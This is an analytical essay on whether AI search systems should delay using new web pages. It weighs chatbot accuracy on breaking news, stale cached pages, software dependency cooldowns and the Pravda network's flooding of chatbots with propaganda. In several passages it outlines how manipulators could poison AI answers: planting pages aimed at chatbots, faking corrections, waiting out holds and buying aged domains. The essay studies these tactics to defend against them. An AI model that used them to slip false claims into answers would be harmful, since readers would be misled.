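Models are not yet dependable at rating claims, although this approach sounds best because it ignores reputation. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the survey's size.

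When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time, but none of them caught a subtler error more than 23% of the time. In the full conversation, when nobody else agreed with the source, the models chose it as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time if it gave impossible statistics, but only 7% to 36% of the time if it gave the bare estimate.

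Giving the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for made them rely less on valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting this source's estimate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the checklist reduced reliance from 0.64 to 0.19 for impossible statistics and from 0.72 to 0.42 for valid ones.

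Checking each claim alone before combining the sources might work better. But in the separate reviews the models criticised every valid claim as well, so a system that discarded whatever they criticised would discard everything. It would have to discard a claim only for a specific, demonstrable error.

Combining several methods seems more practical than relying on any one rating. The system could quickly let through pages from sites that review everything they publish, and judge posts on open platforms by the account, where the platform shares enough about it. It could then reserve the resource-intensive checks for claims that might seriously hurt someone, whatever their source. A false accusation does more damage in a respected newspaper than on an unknown blog, so sources with good records shouldn't be exempt from these checks.

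## What does a delay cost readers and honest publishers?

A delay keeps true information from readers who may need it before the delay ends, and a publisher can lose credit for reporting something first. Delaying a correction harms both readers and publishers. These harms are hard to count because people rarely notice what an answer leaves out.

### Chatbots that denied the news

Early on January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country (The Boston Globe, *Trump Venezuela updates*, 2026). Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, Wired asked four AI systems about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity also denied the capture, but Claude and Google's Gemini did not, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking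 news*.

A probation period did not cause these errors. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT had failed to search the web. Its training data ended in September 2024, so it could not know about the raid without searching. Two days later, Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud", which led the system to use less computing power on it.

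To a reader, though, a hold could look exactly like this. Perplexity said that its information dated from late 2025, but added that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. CJR argues that such answers may persuade people that someone has manipulated them. A system with a hold could avoid misleading readers by saying that it has not used anything published in the past day, though they would still be uninformed.

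The same morning also shows why someone might want a hold. AI-generated photos of the capture were circulating alongside the true reports, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. A hold on all new pages would have kept out both. A system that judged each claim separately could have released reports of the capture once the US president announced it, while still holding the photos.

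Some of these failures last far longer than a news cycle. In Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a user reports that ChatGPT kept naming Eric Adams as mayor of New York in April 2026, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on January 1. This is one person's account on a blog, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Accuracy with and without live search

Chatbots do much worse on recent events when they cannot search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports in six languages over two weeks in February 2026. Four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. On the US and Canadian questions, turning search off cut accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Some of the remaining correct answers were lucky guesses,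 since each question had five options and random guessing would score 20%.

The drop can be larger when there are no options to choose from. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) asked for short factual answers about events in November and December 2025. The questions required information from several articles, and each model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. The table shows the percentage of 200 questions that four of the models answered correctly.

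| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 84.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 20.5 |

Newer models have replaced these, but no model can learn in training about something that happened this morning.

Neither test measures the effect of a hold, because both removed every search result, old and new. A one-day hold would barely affect answers to questions about events from weeks earlier. It would affect answers to the BBC questions much more, since it would exclude most of the reports that contained them. The loss might still be smaller than 31 to 46 points, because some answers were background facts found in older pages, such as the date a Turkish district separated from its neighbour. Researchers could measure the loss by asking the same questions with search limited to pages more than an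 hour, six hours or a day old.

A hold may also conflict with efforts to make chatbots more sceptical. Suzgun and colleagues slipped false details into questions about real events, and GPT-5 accepted them 64% of the time. AI companies have good reason to train chatbots to challenge such questions. But if the system holds back the only reports of a real event, a question about that event will also seem to contain a false detail.

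### Emergencies, recalls and elections

The cost of a delay depends on how long the information stays useful. If a hold lasts T hours and the information is useful for L hours, the share of its useful life that the hold takes away is

T ÷ L, up to a maximum of 100%

The table applies this to a 24-hour hold. The situations and times are invented.

| New information | Useful for | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
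| A polling station moves the evening before an election | 24 hours | 100% |
| A town tells residents to boil their tap water | 2 days | 50% |
| A restaurant outbreak makes customers ill | 5 days | 20% |
| A software company fixes a security flaw | 2 weeks | 7% |
| A manufacturer recalls a child's car seat | 1 year | 0.3% |

Counting every hour as equally valuable understates the harm in the last three rows. A parent who asks about the car seat on the day of the recall could miss the warning and drive with it that afternoon. Attackers can read the company's announcement of the security flaw directly, so the hold delays only the defenders who rely on a chatbot.

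Official notices are fairly easy to exempt. The water company, the manufacturer or the election office has first-hand knowledge of what it announces, and the system can check that the notice appears on its real website. A fake notice on an unknown site would still have to wait. Telling real notices from fake ones matters most just before an election, when a false claim that a polling station has moved can do as much damage as delaying a true one.

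Outbreaks are a harder case because the first useful report may come from a doctor or a local newspaper before any health authority confirms it. Exempting official sources from the delay would not help until the authority published something. It seems better to show readers these early reports, and say who is making the claim and that nobody has confirmed it, than to hold the reports back.

### Pages that change after an AI system has read them

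Even without a probation rule, the stored copies described earlier make AI systems slow to pick up changes. Chen and colleagues measured this with web pages on two sites they ran. They put several secret codes in each page and recorded every request for it. They asked an AI system for one code, then for a different code from the same page. If the second answer was correct and the site had received no new request, the system must have kept a copy of the page.

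Chen and colleagues then changed pages and asked again after various delays. OpenAI's answers began to include the new version after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could keep giving the old one for a day or more. In about 60% of the follow-up questions, OpenAI fetched the new version but still answered from the old one. The researchers could not see inside the system, but they suspect that it answers from its existing copy and uses the fetch to update that copy for the next person.

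The delay also appeared on websites the researchers didn't run. Every 45 minutes for about three days, they asked the AI systems for constantly changing public figures, such as the length of a blockchain. Google's typical answer was nearly current for most of these figures. OpenAI's was about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

AI systems sometimes kept reporting that a page was broken after it had been repaired. If Anthropic received an error from a page, it did not try that page again during the rest of the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and kept telling users that the page was broken. OpenAI waited about 25 minutes before trying again, and then still reported the old error in 70% of trials. xAI detected most repairs promptly, but not when the original error was that the page did not exist.

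Publishers can do little about this. A website can send an instruction that limits how long others may reuse saved copies of its pages, but OpenAI and xAI ignored it in the tests. Anthropic began to obey the strictest version on the test pages in mid-October 2026. Users can't see the problem because answers don't show how old the copy is.

These tests mostly used the companies' developer interfaces and gave the system an exact address, so they do not show how quickly a correction reaches the search index. The test sites were also new, and the companies may treat established sites differently.

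### When a retraction has to wait

A probation rule that covers edits would add to this delay. In an invented example, an AI system holds every new page and every edit for 24 hours. A hoax site and a newspaper both publish false stories on Monday morning.

| Time | On the web | In the chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 am | Both false stories appear | Neither story |
| Monday, 8 pm | The hoax site's host deletes its story | Neither story |
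| Tuesday, 9 am | The newspaper's story is 24 hours old | The newspaper's false story |
| Tuesday, 10 am | The newspaper retracts its story | The newspaper's false story |
| Wednesday, 10 am | The retraction is 24 hours old | The retraction |

The hold keeps out the hoax, but the newspaper's false story stays in use for 25 hours. That is exactly as long as it would have been with no hold, from 9 am on Monday to 10 am on Tuesday. If d is the time the publisher takes to correct a story and T is the holding time, then

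- time in use if corrections also wait = (d + T) − T = d
- time in use if corrections take effect at once = d − T, or zero if T is longer

With immediate corrections, the newspaper's false story would have been in use for one hour. Stored copies could add a day or more, and some platforms keep citing deleted posts for several days.

Deletions should also skip the hold. If the system made the deletion of the hoax wait 24 hours too, it would release the hoax on Tuesday morning and use it for 11 hours, even though the host had already removed it. A hold that delays everything equally only postpones the false claim. This may still help if most people ask on the first day, but the benefit is too small to justify delaying all the true stories as well.

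### Letting corrections skip the queue

Corrections could skip the hold, as Carlini and colleagues proposed for trusted Wikipedia editors. Most websites have no such editors, so the AI company would have to accept corrections from the site that published the claim and make sure nobody else could trigger one.

Google has had a similar problem with its Refresh Outdated Content tool, which lets people report search results that no longer match the page. A request should fail unless the page has disappeared or changed significantly, according to Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool*. But 404 Media's *Journalist Discovers Google Vulnerability That Allowed People to Disappear Specific Pages* describes how someone used the tool to remove two articles by the journalist Jack Poulson from search results, although both were still online. The articles criticized a tech executive, and Poulson noticed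 the removal only because he happened to search for one by its exact title.

Abusers got Google to remove an article by changing the capital letters in its address. Presumably the altered address led to a missing page, and Google then removed the real one. Search Engine Journal reports that Google had known about the flaw since 2023. Restoring an article was easy, but the abuse continued afterwards.

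An AI company could prevent this abuse by checking the exact address in its index before removing a page, and it could tell the site's owner whenever it removes one. It should also treat a server error as a temporary fault, not a retraction. Otherwise, someone who knocked a site offline for a few minutes could keep its pages out of answers for hours.

A manipulator could publish a harmless page, wait for its probation period to end, and then add a false accusation labelled as a correction. The system can block this by acting on removals immediately but holding any new claims. If a newspaper replaces one suspect's name with another, the chatbot would stop using the first name at once and wait before using the second. Readers would get no name in the meantime, which seems better than getting the wrong one.

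This would not speed up corrections from anyone else. When Full Fact debunks a claim, its article is a new page on a different site, so it would be held unless Full Fact counted as a trusted source.

### Publishers who need to be first

Suppose a local news site reports at 9 am that the mayor has awarded a contract to her brother. The AI system holds the story for 24 hours because the site has no track record. At noon a national newspaper, which the system trusts, publishes its own version. For the rest of the day, chatbots cite only the newspaper.

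The local site loses out because the system holds its story longer than the other publisher's. If both had to wait 24 hours, the local story would come out first. Trust tiers therefore shorten the delay for readers, who hear about the contract at noon, but shift some of the harm to small publishers. The system could reduce this harm by releasing the original report as soon as a trusted source confirms and credits it.

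Publishers may lose only a modest number of visits during a delay. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) refers to an estimate that readers click about one in twenty links in AI answers. Being credited in those answers still matters to a site that is trying to build a record or persuade people to subscribe. Holds on Wikipedia hardly changed how many registered newcomers returned, but that offers little reassurance to a publisher that has to pay reporters.

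AI search already concentrates attention on fewer outlets. Carragher compared news sites' traffic with how often five AI systems cited them, using a standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one outlet's share in percent. Four outlets with 25% each give an HHI of 2,500. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the HHI rises to 5,200, which is 2.08 times as high.

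In the median country, Gemini's citations were 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic. The ratio was 1.60 for Copilot, 1.57 for Google's AI Overviews, 1.35 for ChatGPT and 1.23 for Grok. But the most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries, so the systems did not simply favour the most popular site.

Some of this concentration is unavoidable because an AI answer has room for only a few sources. The questions were also mostly in English and weighted towards the United States. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) likewise found that a few outlets received a disproportionate share of citations. Neither study separates the effects of a site's size and age, so they can't show how AI search treats new sites. The earlier tests with a self-hosted site and a fake deodorant brand suggest that new sites already face a delay.

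Local reporting seems to be at a disadvantage even when the publisher is famous. Suzgun and colleagues found that failures to retrieve anything useful were concentrated in questions about very local details and little-known names. All six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap came from the subjects BBC Hindi covers, and the researchers sent all their questions from the United States, which may have favoured English sources. Still, a rule requiring a second source would probably delay Hindi local news longer than American national news, because the system is worse at finding a second source for Hindi local news.

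A delay could hurt whistleblowers most. An employee who reveals that a factory is dumping chemicals may use a new account, have no published record and be the only person willing to talk. A liar's account may look exactly the same to the system. If the company denies the story on its long-established website, a tiered system might use the denial immediately while it holds the accusation. It would be fairer to hold both, or to report both with their sources. An independent researcher who finds a fault in a well-known product could face the same problem.

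### Would a label or a lower ranking cost less?

Ranking new pages lower instead of holding them back works badly for breaking news about familiar subjects. On the morning of Maduro's capture, years of older pages described him as Venezuela's president. Any rule that ranked those pages above the new reports could have produced the same wrong answer. A lower ranking can therefore hide true news, and it does little to stop falsehoods about invented topics, which are the easiest to plant.

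A label should harm readers and publishers much less than a hold, because the information stays available. How well it still protects readers depends on whether they read it and change their minds. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this for labels that mark a claim in an AI answer as new or unchecked. The nearest evidence is discouraging. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* found no significant link between which answers users preferred and the quality of the news sources cited in them. But a list of sources is easier to overlook than a warning in the answer itself, so a label might do better.

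Readers may also soon learn to ignore a label that appears on every new page. If 95 of every 100 new pages are accurate, the label will cast doubt on those 95 to warn about the other five. A system could label only claims that rest on one unknown source or might seriously hurt someone, and give the publication time for everything else.

A test of labels would need to include true claims as well as false ones, because a label that stops people from believing a hoax isn't useful if it also leads them to ignore a notice to boil their water. Researchers could show people the same answers with no label, with "published three hours ago", or with a sentence saying who made the claim and that nobody has confirmed it. They could then ask people how likely they think each claim is to be true and what they would do about it.

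## How long should a delay be, and would manipulators wait it out?

No single holding time suits all new web content, because pages differ in how much harm they can do, how quickly anyone checks them and how soon they lose their value. Software developers have more experience with such delays than AI companies do, and their results suggest that waiting a few days stops many attacks that depend on speed but doesn't stop manipulators who can wait longer.

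### A model of the trade-off

A short formula can show what a good holding time depends on. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from a published study. It uses five quantities:

- T is the holding time, in hours.
- p is the share of new items that someone has manipulated.
- H is the harm each manipulated item does if the system releases it.
- G(T) is the share of manipulated items that someone has detected by time T.
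- v(t) is the value per hour that an honest item would have had for readers at age t.

The average loss per new item is then

L(T) = pH(1 − G(T)) + (1 − p)∫₀ᵀ v(t)dt

The first term is the harm from manipulated items that nobody detected in time, and the second is the value lost while honest items waited. A longer hold reduces the harm but increases the lost value.

If the best holding time is neither zero nor endless, it is the point at which one more hour of waiting prevents exactly as much harm as it costs:

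pH·G′(T) = (1 − p)v(T)

Here G′(T) is the rate at which people detect manipulated items at time T. Once that rate is very low, extending the delay usually does more harm than good.

The model assumes that the system drops every manipulated item someone detects and never drops an honest one. It counts the full harm for anything released undetected, even if someone detects it an hour later. It also assumes that manipulators don't adapt to the hold, which is probably its least realistic assumption. H and v must be in the same unit, such as money, and nobody seems to have measured either for AI answers.

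Suppose a one-day hold raises the share detected from 50% to 90%, roughly as the Wikipedia figures for reverts suggest. If V is the value an honest item loses in that day, the hold is worthwhile when

0.4pH > (1 − p)V

The table shows how much harm a manipulated item would have to do.

| Share of new items that are manipulated | H must be more than |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 2,500 × V |
| 1% | about 248 × V |
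| 5% | about 48 × V |
| 20% | 10 × V |

A shorter hold may be better even when a one-day hold breaks even. Suppose people detect the same fraction of the remaining manipulated items every hour, and honest items lose the same amount of value every hour. With p at 20% and H at 10 times V, a one-day hold leaves the total loss unchanged, but a hold of about ten hours reduces it by about 16%. Each doubling of H makes the best hold about ten hours longer. If H is less than about five times V, it is best not to hold items at all.

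News is an exception, because most of its value is in the first hours. If v falls faster than detection slows down, the equation gives the worst holding time instead of the best one. By then readers have already missed the hours that mattered most, and they lose little by waiting longer. The system should either release such news immediately or hold it long enough for a proper check.

A uniform delay therefore suits few cases. Perhaps one in five posts by new accounts about an unknown brand is planted, while an election office's website is almost never false. A one-day delay might be reasonable for the posts but would do far more harm than good on the official site. No delay is long enough for a page that nobody is checking, because G(T) doesn't rise.

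An AI company could estimate p and G(T) without delaying any pages. It could save a random sample of new pages, have people check them thoroughly, and record when each false page disappeared or someone published a correction.

### Cooldowns for software packages

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). If an attacker steals a package author's login and publishes a malicious version, automated tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. In November 2025, the security engineer William Woodruff argued for "dependency cooldowns", in which developers install a new version only after it has been public for some time. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) quotes his view that cooldowns are free in most cases and stop the majority of high-profile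 attacks.

*Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Woodruff looked at ten attacks and found that the malicious version was available for less than a week in eight of them. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* (Akash) reviews 21 well-known incidents and finds that a seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11, reduced the exposure in two, and not helped with the other eight. Six of the 11 lasted 12 hours or less, so even a one-day wait would have stopped them.

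Akash's list includes four attacks that didn't go through a package registry and one ordinary bug. The seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of the other 16. But both lists leave out attacks that nobody discovered, and most of the attacks they include are famous, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. According to *CHASE* (2026), a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024.

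The best-documented attacks were very short. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to language models. The first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the malicious version went up, and PyPI blocked it 1 hour and 12 minutes later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded it more than 119,000 times. An attack on another package, telnyx, lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes.

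Many tools now have a cooldown setting. pnpm and Yarn, two programs for installing JavaScript packages, added one in September 2025, and npm's own installer followed in February 2026. In the weekly round-ups behind *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026), more tools had added cooldowns than any other new feature by September 2026. *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reported that the Rust language would get an optional cooldown too.

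Some systems now impose a wait by default, and some don't let the user change it. The length of the wait varies widely between systems.

| System | Usual wait | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, automatic updates of extensions | 2 hours | Trusted publishers, updates the user starts by hand |
| pnpm 11 | 1 day | Security fixes that its audit command adds to a list |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update tool | 3 days | Security updates |
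| Debian Linux, from "unstable" to "testing" | 2 to 10 days | Shorter for urgent updates |
| Snyk, automatic upgrades | 21 days | Users can't change the wait |

### Why so many projects chose seven days

The most common setting is seven days, but this may have more to do with convenience than evidence. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, 135 of which had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Each project can set a different delay for each kind of package, and 64.3% of the general delays were seven days.

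In 43 of the 135 projects, the developers added the cooldown after a warning from an automated checker such as zizmor. Nesbitt notes that zizmor by default warns about any cooldown shorter than seven days, so some developers presumably picked seven days to make the warning go away. Tanaka and colleagues say their study doesn't show that either seven days or Dependabot's later default of three days is the best choice. They measured how many projects adopted a cooldown, not how many attacks it prevented.

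GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that three days outlasts most of these attacks without delaying updates more than necessary. It cites a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, apparently Akash's, so GitHub's choice of three days does not independently support his figures.

Still, hardly anyone who tried a cooldown gave it up. Three projects removed it while investigating why Dependabot wasn't proposing updates, and all three later restored it. This suggests waiting is tolerable, at least for developers who chose to do it.

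### What the wait costs developers

Nearly everything a cooldown holds back is harmless. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a seven-day rule that blocked 71 downloads in its first 12 days. The ones Jurković checked were all normal releases.

*One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day scan of 91,949 PyPI packages that found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or 0.1% of the total. At that rate, and with the detection figures from the example above, a one-day hold is worthwhile only if a malicious package does at least about 2,500 times as much harm as delaying an honest one.

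A delay is plausibly worthwhile for software, because a malicious package can steal a company's passwords, while a developer who waits a day for an update can usually keep working with the old version. Someone who asks a chatbot about this morning's earthquake has no old version to use. The same delay can therefore cause little inconvenience for software users and much more for people seeking news, even if the share of bad items is the same.

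Security fixes are the main exception. When a package has a known flaw, attackers can exploit it until developers install the repaired version. Savio objects in *Dependency cooldown considered harmful* that a cooldown delays these fixes. Most tools now let them through. Dependabot opens security updates immediately (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026), and pnpm can exempt versions that repair known flaws (Kochan, *pnpm 11.0*).

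An attacker can't get this exemption just by calling a malicious version an urgent fix. Dependabot opens a security update only after someone has published the flaw as a security advisory, a notice in a separate database. An AI system that lets corrections skip the hold would need similar evidence from outside the page, but the web has no equivalent database of false claims.

A few days' wait is also short compared with how long many projects already take to install fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Java projects that depended on packages with security flaws. In the largest group, 445 cases, the median project began its update 105 days after the flaw became public. Only 90 of these projects, about a fifth, began within a week. A seven-day hold without an exemption would mainly have hurt those 90.

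### Rules that failed to apply

A cooldown can fail if the software meant to enforce it doesn't recognise the setting. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a tool for building software, installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The project had set a seven-day cooldown, but its version of pnpm was too old to recognise the setting and ignored it, according to *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026). The attackers used passwords stolen in this attack to carry out another a week later. npm and pnpm now stop with an error if they don't recognise a setting.

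A delay can also be counted from the wrong date. For one type of package, Dependabot counts from the day the author finished the code rather than the day it was released, so code finished 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day check. An AI system would have the same problem if it relied on the publication date printed on a web page, since the publisher can put any date there. The date the system's own crawler first fetched the text is safer, though it can be long after publication for pages the crawler rarely visits.

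PyPI used to let authors add files to old releases, so someone with a stolen login could have put malicious code into a version that had already passed any cooldown. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. There were no confirmed cases of this attack on PyPI. Websites can't have such a rule because editing old pages is a normal part of running a site, so an AI system would have to start a new delay for the changed text.

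### If everyone waits, who finds the problem?

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a cooldown works only because other people don't have one. They install the malicious version, discover the damage and report it while the cautious developers are still waiting. If everyone waited seven days, the damage would only start on day seven. In the model, G(T) would then stay near zero during the hold for any attack that people discover only by becoming victims.

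The LiteLLM attack gives a rough idea of how many people can wait before this becomes a problem. PyPI received 13 reports from users, or about one for every 9,200 downloads. If reports arrive independently and r is the number expected, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − e^(−r)

If 90% of the downloads had waited, PyPI could have expected 1.3 reports over the same two and a half hours, with a 73% chance of at least one. If 99% had waited, that chance would have fallen to 12%. This assumes that only people who download a package report it. But some of the 13 reports may have come from researchers who would have checked the package anyway.

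Supporters of cooldowns can reply that automated scanners read code as soon as it appears, so they can detect an attack without waiting for someone to be harmed. Heffner, in *Patch fast let it bake*, reports that the security company Socket flagged a malicious version of the popular package axios about six minutes after publication, but that version remained available for about three hours. In that case, a cooldown would have given people time to act on the warning.

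Research on scanners also supports this reply. The scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) took about 34 seconds per package and found 219 malicious packages on PyPI between March and June 2024, all of which PyPI's staff confirmed. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* produced about two false alarms a day, so people could easily check its results.

But if a scanner needs only 34 seconds, it makes more sense to scan each package before release than to ask every developer to wait for days. Paterson proposes a queue at the registry, where scanners examine each new version and the package's authors get a notice that it is waiting. If someone stole an author's login and submitted a release, the author could then stop it. The queue would protect everyone equally, including people who have never heard of cooldowns.

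npm has adopted part of this idea. In July 2026, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan every new package before anyone could install it, which usually takes about five minutes. npm can then release the package, block it or hold it for manual review. OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning* points out that the announcement gives no figures for how well this works, and that npm had already been scanning every version.

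The objection is weaker for AI systems in one way, because readers can still report a page while an AI company is holding it. But pages written for chatbots may have hardly any ordinary readers to report them. Text is also harder to scan than code, because a false sentence about a company can look exactly like a true one, whereas malicious code has to do something unusual, such as sending passwords to a stranger.

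### Manipulators who can wait

Attacks on software show that a delay can't stop a patient attacker. Someone spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, before planting a backdoor in it. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against an attacker who leaves malicious code dormant in a release.

Manipulating a chatbot usually takes much less patience. A seller who invents a product can publish its page a week earlier, or start a week later. If the page would have misled shoppers for a year, a seven-day hold removes about 2% of that time. A firm that sells visibility in AI answers could tell its clients to expect results in eight days instead of one, and use the wait to post more copies. It may also be able to avoid the wait entirely by buying existing accounts and domains.

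Having to wait makes manipulation somewhat harder. Manipulators' posts have to stay on the site until the hold ends, and moderators may delete some of them before then, unless the manipulators own the website. The delay also stops them from reacting quickly to events.

### The Pravda network

The best-known example of patient manipulation is a group of websites called Pravda, which NewsGuard traced to Moscow. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes about 150 sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. The Decoder found that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. NewsGuard concluded that the real audience was chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots,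 study finds* (2025).

In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time. The 15 stories tested had appeared between April 2022 and February 2025, so the oldest had been online for almost three years. A 30-day hold could have affected only the newest ones.

The network publishes nearly 10,000 articles a day, and nobody removes them, so a 30-day hold would have delayed the articles without much reducing the number an AI system could use. At the end of 2024, the system would have been holding about 300,000 articles and could have used the other 3.3 million from that year.

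Time may even help this kind of campaign. Lawfare describes how stories from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, spread through so many layers of websites that they eventually reach search results. McKenzie Sadeghi, who led the NewsGuard audit, writes that false stories have usually circulated for weeks before they appear in an AI answer. Sadeghi now works for a company that sells early detection of such campaigns, so she has a commercial interest in this claim. If she is right, a hold of a few days would usually end long before the story reached a chatbot's users.

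Other researchers doubt that the network influences chatbots much. In the Manchester and Bern study described earlier, few answers referred to Kremlin-linked sites, and most of those included a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. UTS asks whether the alarm about the network is a "moral panic". It is also hard to prove that a chatbot got a story from Pravda, because the network copies material that is available elsewhere.

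Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of test questions, as with the other audits. According to Ridl, chatbots gave links to pro-Kremlin sources far more often when asked about NATO or peace talks than when asked about Ukrainian refugees.

A delay would do little whichever side is right. If the network succeeds by publishing huge numbers of articles, they will still be there when the delay ends. If chatbots use its sites only because reliable sources haven't covered a topic, a delay helps only if one of those sources covers it in the meantime. An AI company would do better to judge the source. Once researchers have identified the network's sites, the company can exclude all of them, including their old articles. It would then need to watch for new domains that publish the same text, and a delay for new domains could give it time to find them.

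### Attacks that depend on speed

A hold works best when the manipulator has only a short time to act. The table gives the likely effects of a one-day hold, based on the reasoning and evidence so far rather than on a test.

| Attack | Does it need speed? | Likely effect of a one-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| A false notice the night before an election that a polling station has moved | Yes, because it is useless after the vote | Stops it, even if nobody detects it |
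| A false name for a suspect in the first hours after an attack | Yes, because reporters will soon publish the real one | Stops much of the harm |
| A false edit just before Wikipedia makes a snapshot | Yes, because editors usually remove it soon | Stops most such edits if the snapshot includes the removals |
| A false article on a hacked news site | Usually, because the owner will probably notice | Stops it if the owner removes it within a day |
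| An invented product on the seller's own website | No | Delays it by a day |
| Propaganda repeated on many sites for years | No | Almost none |

The model treats H as fixed, but some lies, such as the election notice, become harmless after a few hours. A hold can stop these without anyone checking them, which is a benefit the model leaves out. The election office's own announcements would still need the exemption for official notices.

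Most of the successful examples from software resemble the hacked news site. In these cases, the attacker used someone else's package, the real author objected, and the registry removed the malicious version within hours. Software cooldowns are therefore good evidence for holding suspicious changes to established websites, but much weaker evidence for holding new pages about obscure subjects, because those pages have no rightful owner to notice a problem.

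Delays may stop fewer of the attacks that now rely on speed once attackers expect them. In *On Dependency Cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) quotes Woodruff's estimate that a 14-day wait would have prevented nine of the ten attacks he examined, but objects that nobody can know whether this would hold if cooldowns were standard. The attackers in those cases had little reason to hide for two weeks, because most of their targets installed new versions immediately. If AI companies announced a seven-day hold, some manipulators would presumably publish their pages eight days before they needed them. They could do this for events with known dates, such as elections and product launches, but not for an earthquake or a shooting.
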